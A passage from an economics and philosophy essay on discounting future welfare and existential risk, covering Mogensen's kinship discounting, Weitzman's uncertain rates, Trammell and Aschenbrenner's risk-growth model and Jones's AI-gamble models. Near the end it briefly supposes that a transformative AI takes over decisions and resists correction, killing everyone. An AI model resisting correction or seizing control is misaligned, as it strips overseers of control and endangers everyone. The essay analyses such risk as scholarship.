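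In Arrow's more practical version, only the first generation can invest, and giving up one unit of welfare provides every later generation with an extra ten-thousandth of a unit a year, forever. Without discounting, the total gain is infinite, so the sacrifice is worthwhile, and so is almost any further sacrifice on the same terms. At a ρ of 1%, the stream is worth only a hundredth of a unit, so the first generation need not make the sacrifice.

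One reply is to give up continuity. Mintz-Woo reports that Broome thinks Koopmans's result should count against continuity instead of against equal treatment. The version of continuity in the example above is open to suspicion because it treats two futures as nearly the same if they differ only a very long time from now, which is close to assuming that the distant future hardly matters.

Chichilnisky and colleagues instead argue that planners don't need to rank every possible endless future. If the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, and each person's welfare has an upper and a lower limit, the planner can add up expected welfare without discounting for anything except the chance of extinction. The expected number of people is finite if population is stable and the annual extinction risk is constant. With 100 million births a year and an annual risk of 0.1%, about 100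 billion future people are expected.

This reply works only if the hazard does not fall too far. If there were even a small chance that humanity would last forever, the expected number of people would be infinite and the conflict would return. The problem does not arise if Ramsey was right that everything will eventually die.

Koopmans and Diamond did not use their results to argue that governments should discount the welfare of later generations. Chichilnisky and colleagues think Koopmans was studying the choices of a single consumer, and Arrow quotes him as preferring neutrality between generations. Diamond has said that the results should not settle how society treats its descendants.

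The results also do not determine a rate. If welfare has limits, a ρ of 0.001% makes the sums finite, as 5% does. At 0.001%, the planner in the toy case would not accept an extinction less than about 393,000 years away.

Chichilnisky also objects to discounted totals because, when a planner prefers one future to another on this basis, there is always some date after which nothing could reverse the preference. She calls this a dictatorship of the present. For the toy planner with ρ at 3%, for example, no extinction more than 131 years away could outweigh the 2% gain.

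### People may favour those close to them

Caney argues that when someone lives is the wrong sort of fact to reduce their moral status. Mogensen replies that people who care more about their own children than about strangers do not usually think that strangers have a lower moral status. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he does not think that everybody should care most about her. Similarly, a generation might favour its children and grandchildren over later people without believing that later people matter less in themselves.

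Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship. Parfit objected that kinship makes no difference when people inflict serious harm, but Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Someone might be allowed to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one stranger, but would have much stronger reasons not to divert it towards their own child. In this example a parent has an extra reason to spare their child, but that does not show that a parent may kill a stranger to make the child 2% better off, which is closer to what the adopters of a dangerous technology would be doing.

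Parfit also objected that concern for descendants should not keep falling for ever, and Mogensen agrees. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, so as kinship fades, our concern falls only to what we owe a stranger. Suppose people may give themselves ten times the weight of a stranger, and the extra weight halves every thirty years. People born in thirty years then count for 55% as much as people now, those born in sixty years for 33%, and those born in three hundred years for just over 10%. The yearly discount rate is about 2% over the first thirty years, but only 0.03% between years 270 and 300. Partiality can therefore justify a rate that starts high and falls towards zero, but not a constant one.

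Mogensen also uses this to test particular rates. After 500 years at 1.5%, welfare has about 1/1,710 of its original weight. Anyone who accepts that weight for their own descendants should be willing to put one member of their own group ahead of 1,710 strangers alive today. Mogensen thinks this would take excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500, leaving aside the chance of extinction.

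A floor like this matters a great deal over long periods. If eight billion people die a thousand years from now, a planner with a constant ρ of 1.5% gives their deaths about as much weight as 2,700 deaths today. With the floor, their deaths count for at least as much as 16 million deaths today.

Kinship also seems to apply only to some people. Many citizens of rich countries have no closer relationship to today's poor than to the poor of the next century, so kinship gives them no reason to prefer either group. Mogensen replies that decisions about problems such as climate change, dangerous biotechnology and AI belong to humanity as a whole. From humanity's point of view, the next generation are its children and no one is a stranger. But he does not think the absence of strangers permits steeper discounting, because we would owe some concern to other humans if we discovered them on a distant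 planet, and it is only an accident that they do not exist.

A falling discount rate leads to plans that later planners predictably overturn, which Broome considers irrational. Mogensen argues that this is no more irrational than two parents each favouring their own child, because the later planners are different people with different descendants. Still, a generation that banned a technology from 2100 onwards could not count on the people of 2100 to keep the ban.

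Mogensen's floor changes the decision in the toy case. Suppose the technology would kill everyone in 300 years, and humanity would otherwise last a million years. A planner with a constant ρ of 1.5% values the gain at about 1.3 years of present welfare and the loss at 0.7, and so accepts the technology. If no later year counts for less than 1/500 of this one, the gain is worth at most six years of present welfare and the loss about 2,000, so the planner rejects it. Mogensen concludes that partiality does not spare the present generation from having to make very large sacrifices.

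### People already discount in markets and elections

Nordhaus and Stern disagreed partly about whether economists should choose ρ at all. Nordhaus wanted the discount rate, r, to match the returns that people accept in markets, while Stern treated ρ as an ethical question. Greaves reports Nordhaus's ρ as 1%, but Mogensen gives it as 1.5%, which would raise Nordhaus's r from 5% to 5.5%. Stern used a ρ of 0.1% and an r of 1.4%.

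Nordhaus accused Stern of adopting the "lofty vantage point of the world social planner" and of relying on a British utilitarian tradition. But Mogensen points out that Nordhaus also uses his climate model to recommend a single policy for the whole world. John Rawls also rejected pure time preference, although he was a leading critic of utilitarianism.

A better argument for using market rates is that later generations would rather the government invested money at those rates than spent it on a precaution with a lower return, provided they would receive the proceeds. Suppose a government can spend £1 million on a precaution that returns 1.4% a year or invest it at 5%. After a century the precaution has produced about £4 million and the investment about £131 million.

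Arrow doubted that governments work like this. They pay for most projects through taxes, which reduce consumption more than investment, so the money would not otherwise have earned 5%. He also noted that market returns vary widely. Short-term US Treasury bills, a nearly riskless investment, returned an average of 1% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978.

Even if everyone agreed on the market rate, they could not infer ρ from it, because different pairs of ρ and γ give the same r. With 2% growth, a 5% return is compatible even with Stern's ρ of 0.1%, if γ is 2.45.

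People alive in 2300 cannot vote, lend or borrow today, so market prices depend on what living people want for themselves and, to some extent, for their heirs. Arrow concluded that cutting emissions and other very long-term public investments are matters of moral obligation, because the people who decide will not bear the consequences. Voters can choose a government that discounts, but Parfit's reply to the argument from democracy still applies, and most of the people affected may not have been born yet.

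Tyler Cowen distinguishes impatience within a life from impatience between generations in *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. If people's welfare consists in getting what they want, a basketball fan's wish for the team to win sooner rather than later counts for something, however irrational it is. Between generations, no single person has a preference that could count in this way, so this argument for discounting does not apply.

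The choice of ρ may matter less for climate change than the dispute suggests. Arrow wrote in 2007 that the case for limiting carbon dioxide held whichever side was right about ρ. But Stern pointed out that a planner can make estimated damages as small as they like by raising ρ enough.

If extinction is distant enough, the choice of ρ determines whether a planner adopts the technology. In the toy case, a planner with ρ at 1.5% accepts any extinction at least 262 years away. That planner would adopt a technology that kills everyone in 300 years, but a planner using Stern's rate would refuse it.

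### The right rate is uncertain

A planner who has heard all these arguments may still not know which discount rate is right. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this uncertainty lowers the rate for the distant future, because a planner should average the weights that the candidate rates give to a future benefit rather than the rates themselves.

Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Over 100 years, a benefit keeps 37% of its value at 1% and 0.76% at 5%. The average is 18.9%, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.7%. Over 300 years, the benefit keeps 5.1% of its value at 1% and less than a millionth at 5%. The average is 2.5%, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.2%. The 5% rate has almost no influence by then because it adds almost nothing to the average. A planner who averaged the two rates and discounted at 3% would give the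 benefit in year 300 only about 1/180 of the weight Weitzman recommends.

Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that a similar argument can give the opposite answer. The planner can convert present costs into future value instead of converting future benefits into present value. A pound invested for 100 years grows to £2.70 at 1% and £131.50 at 5%, and the average of £67.10 corresponds to a rate of 4.3%. Over 300 years the rate rises to nearly 4.8%. Most economists who have since worked on the puzzle think something like Weitzman's result is correct, but they disagree about why.

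Gollier's puzzle concerns returns on money. It does not arise when the hazard rate is uncertain, because the weights are then chances of survival, which the planner has to average. Uncertainty about ρ is harder to handle because it is partly moral uncertainty, and not everyone thinks that people should average the weights from conflicting moral views.

If they should, small doubts have large effects. In the toy case, someone certain that ρ is 5% would accept the technology only if extinction were at least 79 years away, and someone certain that it is 1% only if extinction were at least 393 years away. Someone who thinks the two rates equally likely would require at least 375 years. If ρ might be zero, the weight on future welfare never falls below the probability that it is zero. Someone who is 90% confident in a ρ of 5%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that Sidgwick and Parfit were right,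 should give welfare in the year 3000 at least a tenth of the weight of welfare today.

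## Models in which risk rises with technology

The planner in the toy case could only accept or refuse a single technology, whereas societies face a long series of them and can pay to make them safer. Economists have modelled such choices since the 1970s. In some of their models, a planner who discounts future welfare lets the danger grow for decades before spending anything to reduce it, even though the planner knows exactly how large it is.

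### Two early models

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, lists a 1976 paper by the economist Maureen Cropper among the models of environmental catastrophe in which the chance of disaster depends on a stock that the planner controls, such as accumulated pollution. A simplified calculation, which isn't Cropper's own, shows why discounting matters so much for a stock. Suppose a year's production raises welfare by 2% for that year only, but leaves waste that adds h to the hazard rate forever. The future is worth 1/ρ without the waste and 1/(ρ + h) with it, a loss of about h/ρ². The planner therefore accepts the waste if h is less than 0.02ρ², which is about 1 in 56,000 a year at a ρ of 3% and 1 in 500,000 at 1%. Tripling ρ therefore raises the acceptable danger ninefold, compared with threefold in the toy case, where the benefit lasted as long as the danger.

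In Charles Jones's 2016 model, which economists call "Russian roulette", only inventing new technologies risks catastrophe. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe it, each proportional increase in technology carries the same chance of catastrophe, however quickly it happens. If γ is above 1, the planner develops technology up to a certain level and then stops for good.

The stopping point does not depend on ρ. Each advance raises welfare in every later year and also puts all those years at risk, so ρ cancels, as it did for a one-time risk in the toy case. If γ is 1.5 and each doubling of technology carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, the planner stops when people consume about 18 times as much as they need for life to be better than death, whether ρ is 0.1% or 3%.

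*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes models by Jones and by Aschenbrenner in which inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. As people get richer, extra consumption benefits them less while survival matters as much as ever, so society shifts effort towards safety and accepts slower growth.

### Choosing between consumption and safety

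Aschenbrenner circulated a first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* in 2019. It suggested that humanity may be rich enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing this. Trammell joined as co-author, and the 2024 version uses a simpler model.

In that model, A stands for the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume. They actually consume a fraction x of it, so consumption is C = Ax. They give up the rest for safety, either by banning risky ways of producing things or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

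δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale of the danger. (In this formula δ is a hazard rate and not a discount rate.) If technology advances by 1% and x stays the same, the hazard rises by about α%. If people give up 1% of their consumption, it falls by about β%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society could always make itself safer by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. Without this assumption, a catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. They also assume that β is above 1, so that each further sacrifice reduces the hazard by less than the one before.

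The planner chooses x at every date to maximise expected discounted welfare. The discount rate ρ covers pure time preference and any natural extinction risk that nobody can prevent. The choice also depends on v, the value of the future. This is the discounted welfare the planner expects from now on, allowing for the chance that a catastrophe ends it early.

Suppose people are consuming everything they can, and the planner considers giving up 1%. The cost is 1% of A^(1−γ), the welfare that people would get from a proportional increase in consumption. The benefit is a β% cut in the hazard, and each unit of hazard avoided saves v. The planner starts making sacrifices when the benefit catches up with the cost, which happens when

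A^(1−γ) = β · δ · v

Putting in the formula for the hazard with x at 1 gives the level of technology at which this happens:

A^(α+γ−1) = 1/(δ̄ · β · v)

Until then, x stays at 1 and the hazard grows at α times the growth rate of technology. The planner knows about the danger throughout, but values consumption more than the safety that giving some of it up would provide.

If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls, because people come to gain little from further consumption but still have a valuable future to lose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economists' term for a curve that rises and then falls as a country develops. The hazard falls fast enough for humanity to have some chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making.

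### A simulation that starts in 1949

To illustrate the model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a ρ of 2%, a γ of 1.5 and technology growth of 2% a year. They set α at 1, β at 2, the starting level of technology at 2 and δ̄ at 0.00012. Year 0 can stand for 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, which makes year 75 roughly the present. They chose δ̄, α and β partly to give a hazard rate of about 0.1% in year 75, which matches Stern's figure.

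With γ at 1.5, welfare in any year is 2(1 − 1/√C). It is zero when C is 1, the level at which life is no better than death, and it can never exceed 2. The value of the future therefore has an upper limit too:

v = 1/(ρ(γ − 1))

The upper limit of v is 100 when ρ is 2%. In year 75, technology is about 9, and giving up 1% of consumption would lose 0.0033 units of welfare. It would also cut the hazard by 2%, but that is worth at most 0.0022, even with v at its limit, so the planner still sacrifices nothing. Safety spending begins in about year 100, when the hazard has risen to 0.18% a year and the welfare loss and the benefit are both about 0.0026.

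From then on, potential consumption keeps growing at 2% a year, but actual consumption eventually grows at only 0.8%, because the planner spends more than half of the growth on safety. The hazard falls by about 0.4% a year in the long run, which halves it roughly every 170 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe from year 75 onward.

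Rising wealth changes the planner's decision because it makes life more valuable relative to consumption. In year 0, a year of life is worth slightly less than a year's consumption. By year 75, it is worth four times a year's consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the starting level of technology to produce this figure, which is close to an estimate for the United States.

They acknowledge that the long period with no sacrifices is unrealistic. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, and they think the total is much higher if it includes consumption lost to regulation and spending that also prevents smaller disasters. A different formula for the first few sacrifices would let safety spending begin while the hazard was still rising, without changing what happens in the long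 run.

### How much difference ρ makes

Trammell and Aschenbrenner report this simulation for only one value of ρ, but their starting condition gives approximate dates for others. If v is at its upper limit, safety spending starts after about 90 years when ρ is 2% and about 67 years when ρ is 1%. These dates, which do not appear in the paper, are somewhat too early because v is still below its limit when the spending starts. Correcting for this gives about 100 and 78 years. The table applies the same method to two other rates and adds rough survival chances.

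| Pure time preference (ρ) | Safety spending starts, with v at its limit | Safety spending starts, with v below its limit | Highest hazard rate | Chance of survival from year 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | year 103 | year 113 | 0.23% | 57% |
| 2% | year 90 | year 100 | 0.18% | 65% |
| 1% | year 67 | year 78 | 0.11% | 78% |
| 0.1% | at once | at once | 0.02% | 96% |

In this model, a planner with ρ at 2% lets the danger rise for about 22 years longer than one with ρ at 1%, which lowers humanity's chance of survival by about 13 percentage points. All the planners agree about the hazard and the cost of safety, so the difference comes from discounting.

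The outcome in the last row requires a large sacrifice. By year 75, the planner with ρ at 0.1% is already giving up about 60% of potential consumption, while the other three are giving up nothing. That is nearly as large as the sacrifice that Arrow thought no generation could be asked to make.

The dates also depend on many things besides ρ. Halving δ̄ would delay the start of safety spending by about 23 years, about as long as doubling ρ would. Someone who saw a society ignoring a growing danger could not tell from this alone whether the society was impatient or believed the danger was small.

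### If welfare has no upper limit

The result is much worse if γ is 1 or less. Welfare can then grow without limit as people get richer, so a proportional increase in consumption never loses its appeal. When γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant rate:

δ* = (ρ − ρ_min)(1 − γ)/(β + γ − 1)

The planner has a best policy only if ρ is above ρ_min, which here is (β − α)(1 − γ)g/β. The long-run hazard rises with ρ. If γ is 0.5 and the other values are those of the simulation, ρ_min is 0.5%, and the hazard settles at 0.5% a year when ρ is 2% or 0.17% when ρ is 1%. Once the hazard has settled, humanity can expect to last another 200 years at the higher ρ and 600 at the lower one.

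A constant hazard makes catastrophe certain eventually. At exactly γ = 1, the hazard keeps falling, but so slowly that catastrophe is still certain. With ρ at 2%, the hazard approaches 1/t in year t, so humanity has about a 50% chance of surviving from year 500 to year 1000, and the same chance of surviving from year 1000 to year 2000. With ρ at 1%, each of those chances is about 71%. Whether the hazard is constant or γ = 1, a lower ρ postpones catastrophe but cannot prevent it as long as ρ is positive.

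Whether humanity has any chance of lasting survival therefore depends on γ, while ρ affects how large that chance is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concentrate on values of γ above 1 because these produce their main results and because macroeconomic studies support them. Those studies measure how people respond to modest changes in income or interest rates, so it is harder to know whether γ stays above 1 for people who are a hundred times richer.

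### Getting richer and becoming more patient

Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that greater wealth acts much like greater patience, since both make the planner more willing to give up consumption for safety. Once safety spending is under way, and with the parameter values used in the simulation, doubling A cuts the fraction that people consume by about 34%, and halving ρ cuts it by about 24%.

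The effects on survival differ more, because better technology also brings new dangers. Doubling technology in year 75 would move society about 35 years ahead along its path and let it skip the risk of those years, raising its chance of survival from 65% to about 69%. Halving ρ would raise it to about 78%.

Even someone who cares only about survival still has a reason to favor faster growth. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and society will eventually pass through every level, faster growth means less time at each dangerous level. The yearly hazard may rise at first, because riskier technologies arrive sooner, but the total risk falls. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap forward in year 75 raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Expecting faster growth also helps, because people with a better future ahead have more reason to protect it.

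Stopping altogether would be the worst choice on these assumptions, because society would face the same hazard forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be much lower for a while, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. In their slides for a 2025 conference, they add that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. A person who discounts heavily may therefore want slower development than someone who cares equally about every generation. This is the reverse of the usual claim that discounting makes people rush into dangerous technology.

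The argument weakens if the danger comes from developing technologies rather than having them. If doubling the speed of research doubles the yearly hazard, the total risk stays the same, because the research takes half as long. Jones's model has this result. If the hazard more than doubles, faster research is more dangerous unless people respond by spending enough extra on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that they often would, but only if the same precaution can cover several experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases can. Safety equipment does not meet this condition, because every laboratory needs its own.

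The argument also depends on policy keeping pace with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of technology. The hazard rate at time t is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, so the chance of survival is 14%. If A grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

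### The December 2025 revision

In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly ask whether speeding up technology raises or lowers total risk. In the December 2025 version, they ask which growth rate minimizes it. They conclude that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth raises both consumption and the chance of survival, so people don't have to trade one for the other. They also emphasize the dangers of existing technology more in the newer abstract.

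*Strategy* (2026), an issue of 2PM's business newsletter, reproduces some of the revised text, in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that growth can be too fast for safety if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest rate is then finite, but it remains above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

As a made-up example, suppose a society has to pass through a dangerous range of technology, which takes 50 years at 2% growth. Existing technology carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, or about 5% over the 50 years. New experiments add another 5%, and their yearly risk rises with the square of the growth rate. At 1% growth the passage takes 100 years, so existing technology contributes about 10% and experiments 2.5%. At 4% growth it takes 25 years, so existing technology contributes about 2.5% and experiments 10%. The total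 risk is about 12.5% at both of these rates and about 10% at 2% growth, which is the safest rate.

The 2024 version explicitly does not argue against regulating risky technologies, so 2PM goes too far in treating the revision as an argument against pausing technology in general. The revision accepts that people may lower risk by speeding up vaccines while discouraging research that makes it easier to engineer pathogens. A pause can also be worthwhile if its main effect is to prevent dangerous experiments. Gan makes the same distinction for AI, where a pause temporarily stops the risk of building a stronger model but leaves the danger from models already in use.

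### Whether people can buy safety

The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the earlier version of the model in Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft. According to *Summary*, a forum post about one of Thorstad's papers, he considers the draft's rise and fall of risk the best argument that humanity is in a "time of perils", a short period of unusually high risk that will end if humanity gets through it. But he objects that the draft treats consumption as the source of the danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. If so, a richer society may have little power to reduce the danger by consuming less.

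Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe the 2024 model is robust to this criticism. The model does answer part of the criticism, since better technology now raises the hazard if people keep consuming the same fraction of what they could. But they also write the hazard in terms of consumption, as δ̄ · A^(α−β) · C^β. With the values in the simulation, this is δ̄C²/A, so better technology lowers the hazard at any fixed level of consumption.

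This result depends mainly on the assumption that β is larger than α, which is more plausible for some dangers than others. A country can make reactors safer by accepting more expensive electricity. It is less clear how much consumption people would have to give up to stop anyone from misusing published instructions for making a pathogen. If no realistic sacrifice would be enough, neither growing wealth nor a lower ρ will reduce the hazard.

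The model also assumes that a single planner sets the correct policy for everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that actual policy may be much worse, and cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even if future welfare is discounted at a conventional rate. If that is right, discounting alone cannot explain the neglect, because a planner who discounted at the conventional rate would spend more.

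### The Paradox of Doom

In the model of rising and falling risk, greater danger eventually leads people to spend more on safety. In the Paradox of Doom that Growiec and Prettner describe, people who recognise the danger instead discount the future more heavily and so invest less in prevention, which makes extinction even more likely.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model already includes part of this effect. Danger in later years reduces v, the value of the future, so a planner will sacrifice less to protect it. But the benefit of a precaution is the reduction in risk multiplied by v, and the same precaution may remove more risk when the hazard is higher.

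A simple test is to suppose that welfare would be 1 a year for ever if nothing went wrong. There is a constant hazard rate M, and a precaution would permanently cut it by a fraction f. The future is worth 1/(ρ + M) without the precaution and 1/(ρ + (1 − f)M) with it. The gain is the difference between them:

fM/((ρ + M)(ρ + (1 − f)M))

When M is close to zero, the gain is small because there is hardly any danger to remove. As M grows, the gain rises at first. It falls only once M is above

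ρ/√(1 − f)

The table shows the gain from halving the hazard when ρ is 1%, measured in years of present welfare. A gain of 10 means that the precaution is worth as much as ten years of life at the present level of welfare. The last column gives the largest share of their welfare that people should be willing to give up every year, for as long as humanity lasts, to keep the precaution in place.

| Hazard rate before the precaution (M) | Gain from halving it, in years of present welfare | Largest yearly sacrifice worth making |
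|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.3 | 4.5% |
| 1% | 16.7 | 25% |
| 1.4% | 17.2 | 29% |
| 5% | 11.9 | 42% |
| 10% | 7.6 | 45% |

The paradox appears in the middle column only when the hazard is above about 1.4% a year, which is 14 times the 0.1% that Stern assumed. If people currently think the hazard is close to zero, as Growiec and Prettner suggest politicians do, learning that it is 1% should make them more willing to pay for the precaution. With a ρ of 5%, close to the rates economists use to calibrate models of whole economies, the gain from halving the hazard would begin to fall only when the hazard was above 7% a year.

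The paradox is also absent from the last column. The most that people should give up each year is fM/(ρ + M), which keeps rising with the hazard. A high hazard shortens the expected future, but it also shortens the time over which people expect to pay. The paradox therefore applies mainly to precautions paid for all at once, such as building a permanent refuge, and much less to those with yearly costs, such as monitoring for new diseases.

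Growiec and Prettner leave out pure time preference, and when ρ is zero the gain in the middle column always falls as the hazard rises. This may make the paradox look more serious than it is. Halving a hazard of 0.1% is worth 1,000 years of present welfare, and halving a hazard of 1% is worth 100 years. A planner with no pure time preference therefore gains less from halving the hazard when it is higher, but still has a very strong reason to do so.

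Growiec and Prettner also recognise an exception. If people believe that a measure will work, they can approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. Growiec and Prettner mention pausing the development of dangerous AI capabilities as a possible example. The exception is broad, because people rarely have reason to pay for a precaution that they do not expect to work.

The paradox is more convincing when people learn about dangers that the precaution would not affect. Suppose ρ is 1% and a planner can permanently remove one danger with a hazard of 0.1% a year. If there are no other dangers, this is worth about 9.1 years of present welfare. If the planner then learns of other, unpreventable dangers that add up to 1% a year, removing the first is worth only about 2.4 years.

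## Models of a single gamble on advanced AI

A planner can add more safety later if danger rises slowly with technology, but may not have that chance with advanced AI. A very powerful system with the wrong goals might kill everyone soon after it was switched on, while one that worked might benefit people for thousands of years. A planner who gives more weight to later generations could accept a larger risk, because those generations would receive most of the benefit.

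### A gamble in which ρ cancels

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. (The paper first appeared as a working paper in 2023.) Running the AI for T years multiplies everyone's consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and leaves humanity with a chance e^(−hT) of surviving, where h is the yearly risk. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and consumption c then stays the same for ever. With N people who each get welfare u(c) a year, expected welfare is

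e^(−hT) · N · u(c)/ρ

Suppose the planner runs the AI slightly longer. The extra risk costs h · u(c) · N/ρ. The extra growth is worth g · c · u′(c) · N/ρ, where u′(c) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. The planner stops when the cost equals the gain. Both contain N/ρ, which cancels and leaves

u(c)/(c · u′(c)) = g/h

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it from the value of a statistical life, which is inferred from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. In the United States, that value is around $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

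If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, g/h is 10. The planner runs the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With γ at 1, the value of life rises slowly, so consumption has to grow 55-fold first, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three risk. With γ at 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. If the yearly risk were 2%, g/h would be 5, and the planner would never switch the AI on. Jones made up both yearly risk figures for illustration.

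None of these results depends on ρ, but only because nobody in the model gets richer unless the AI is running. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an essay on an online forum, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year whenever the AI is off. In one case the planner then runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37. Ordinary growth also brings ρ back into the decision. With γ at 1, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk, the planner stops when

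ln(c) = 2 − 0.02/ρ

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. At a ρ of 4%, this means running the AI for 15 years, with a total risk of 14%. At 2% it means 10 years and a risk of just under 10%, and at 1% the planner never starts. People would have become rich without AI, only more slowly, and a patient planner minds the delay less than the chance of losing everything.

### Unlimited wealth and longer lives

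In a second model, Jones gives the planner a single choice between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it. The whole risk, p, comes at the moment of adoption. Let W be the value of the future without AI, and G the extra value that AI adds if humanity survives. The planner adopts if (1 − p)(W + G) is greater than W, so the highest acceptable risk is

p = G/(W + G)

A lower ρ raises both W and G, because later years count for more. It raises the acceptable risk only if G grows by a larger proportion than W.

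Jones first considers an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once. If γ is 2 and welfare is 6 a year at today's US consumption, welfare can never exceed 7 a year. Without AI, consumption growth of 2% a year would raise it to almost 6.9 within a century, so the AI mostly brings forward gains that people would have had anyway.

In Jones's baseline, W is 325 and G is 25, which gives an acceptable risk of 7.1%. With less discounting, W rises to 1,234 but G only to 39, so the acceptable risk falls to 3.1%. (Jones chooses a value for the difference between ρ and the birth rate. If births would otherwise just replace deaths, ρ is 2% in the baseline and 0.55% in the second case.) Replacing infinite wealth with 10% growth lowers the baseline acceptable risk only to 4.9%.

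The effect of discounting reverses if AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The planner then accepts more risk when discounting the future less. G is 142 in the baseline and about 12,770 with less discounting, so the acceptable risk of extinction rises from 30.4% to 91.2%.

This happens because Jones keeps births at a fixed share of the population, so when fewer people die each year, the population grows by an extra 0.5% a year forever. The planner adds up everyone's welfare, so at a ρ of 0.55%, population growth offsets almost all of the discounting, and each year is worth only 0.05% less than the one before. About 61% of the value of the future with AI then lies more than a thousand years away, by which time a population of eight billion would have grown to about 1.2 trillion.

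Jones argues that the result does not require permanent population growth. In another example, the number of births each year stays the same and AI doubles lifespans. The population eventually doubles and then stays constant, and a planner who does not discount accepts a risk of up to 50%. The result still depends on some population growth, because if births halved and the population stayed the same size, longer lives would add nothing to the planner's total, which counts years of life regardless of who lives them.

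The table applies Jones's assumptions to all three possibilities, with γ set to 2 and infinite wealth. When the population stays constant, the acceptable risk is the same whether or not AI lengthens lives.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | Population stays the same | Deaths halve, same number of births each year | Deaths halve, births rise with population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.6% | 20% | 24% |
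| 2% | 7.1% | 23% | 30% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 29% | 52% |
| 0.55% | 3.1% | 34% | 91% |

Whether a lower ρ makes the planner accept more risk therefore depends on how much it matters that additional people exist, a question in population ethics. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), the blogger harsimony tested this by assuming that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. If every extra person adds the same value, the planner accepts a risk of 52%. The accepted risk falls to 36% if value rises with the logarithm of population, and to 8% if it levels off even faster. Some calculations, such as those by Jones (2025) and Nick Bostrom (2026), count only people alive today.

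Jones also points out that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that extinction is far worse than a disaster with survivors would want lower limits than these.

### The same extinction, now or later

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares immediate and delayed extinction in one framework. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity.) The paper considers transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and assumes that this AI takes over the most important decisions. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without transformative AI, but growth might reach 30% with it. If the AI has the wrong goals from the start, everyone dies immediately. An AI whose goals are good at first might still kill everyone later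 if it resists correction when circumstances change.

The table gives their results for 30% growth. The figures for extinction after 50 years also allow for a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | Certain extinction: earliest date accepted (γ = 1.5) | Immediate extinction: highest chance accepted (γ = 1) | Immediate extinction: highest chance accepted (γ = 1.5) | Extinction after 50 years: highest chance accepted (γ = 1.5) |
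|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3,567 years | 88% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 613 years | 69% | 0.22% | 0.35% |
| 3% | 196 years | 45% | 0.28% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 118 years | 34% | 0.28% | 3.3% |

(The paper's text gives one of the 0.28% figures as 0.0028%, but the table and the later discussion show that 0.28% is right.)

When extinction is delayed, a higher ρ makes the planner accept more risk, as in the toy case, even if extinction is possible but not certain. With γ at 1.5, a fifty-year delay has almost no effect on the probability of extinction the planner accepts when ρ is 0.2%, but raises it twelvefold when ρ is 5%.

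The planner also accepts more continuing risk when ρ is higher. In one version, the hazard rate rises with consumption towards an upper limit. With γ at 1.5, the planner accepts a limit of about 1 in 625,000 a year if ρ is 0.2%, and about 1 in 6,700 a year if ρ is 5%.

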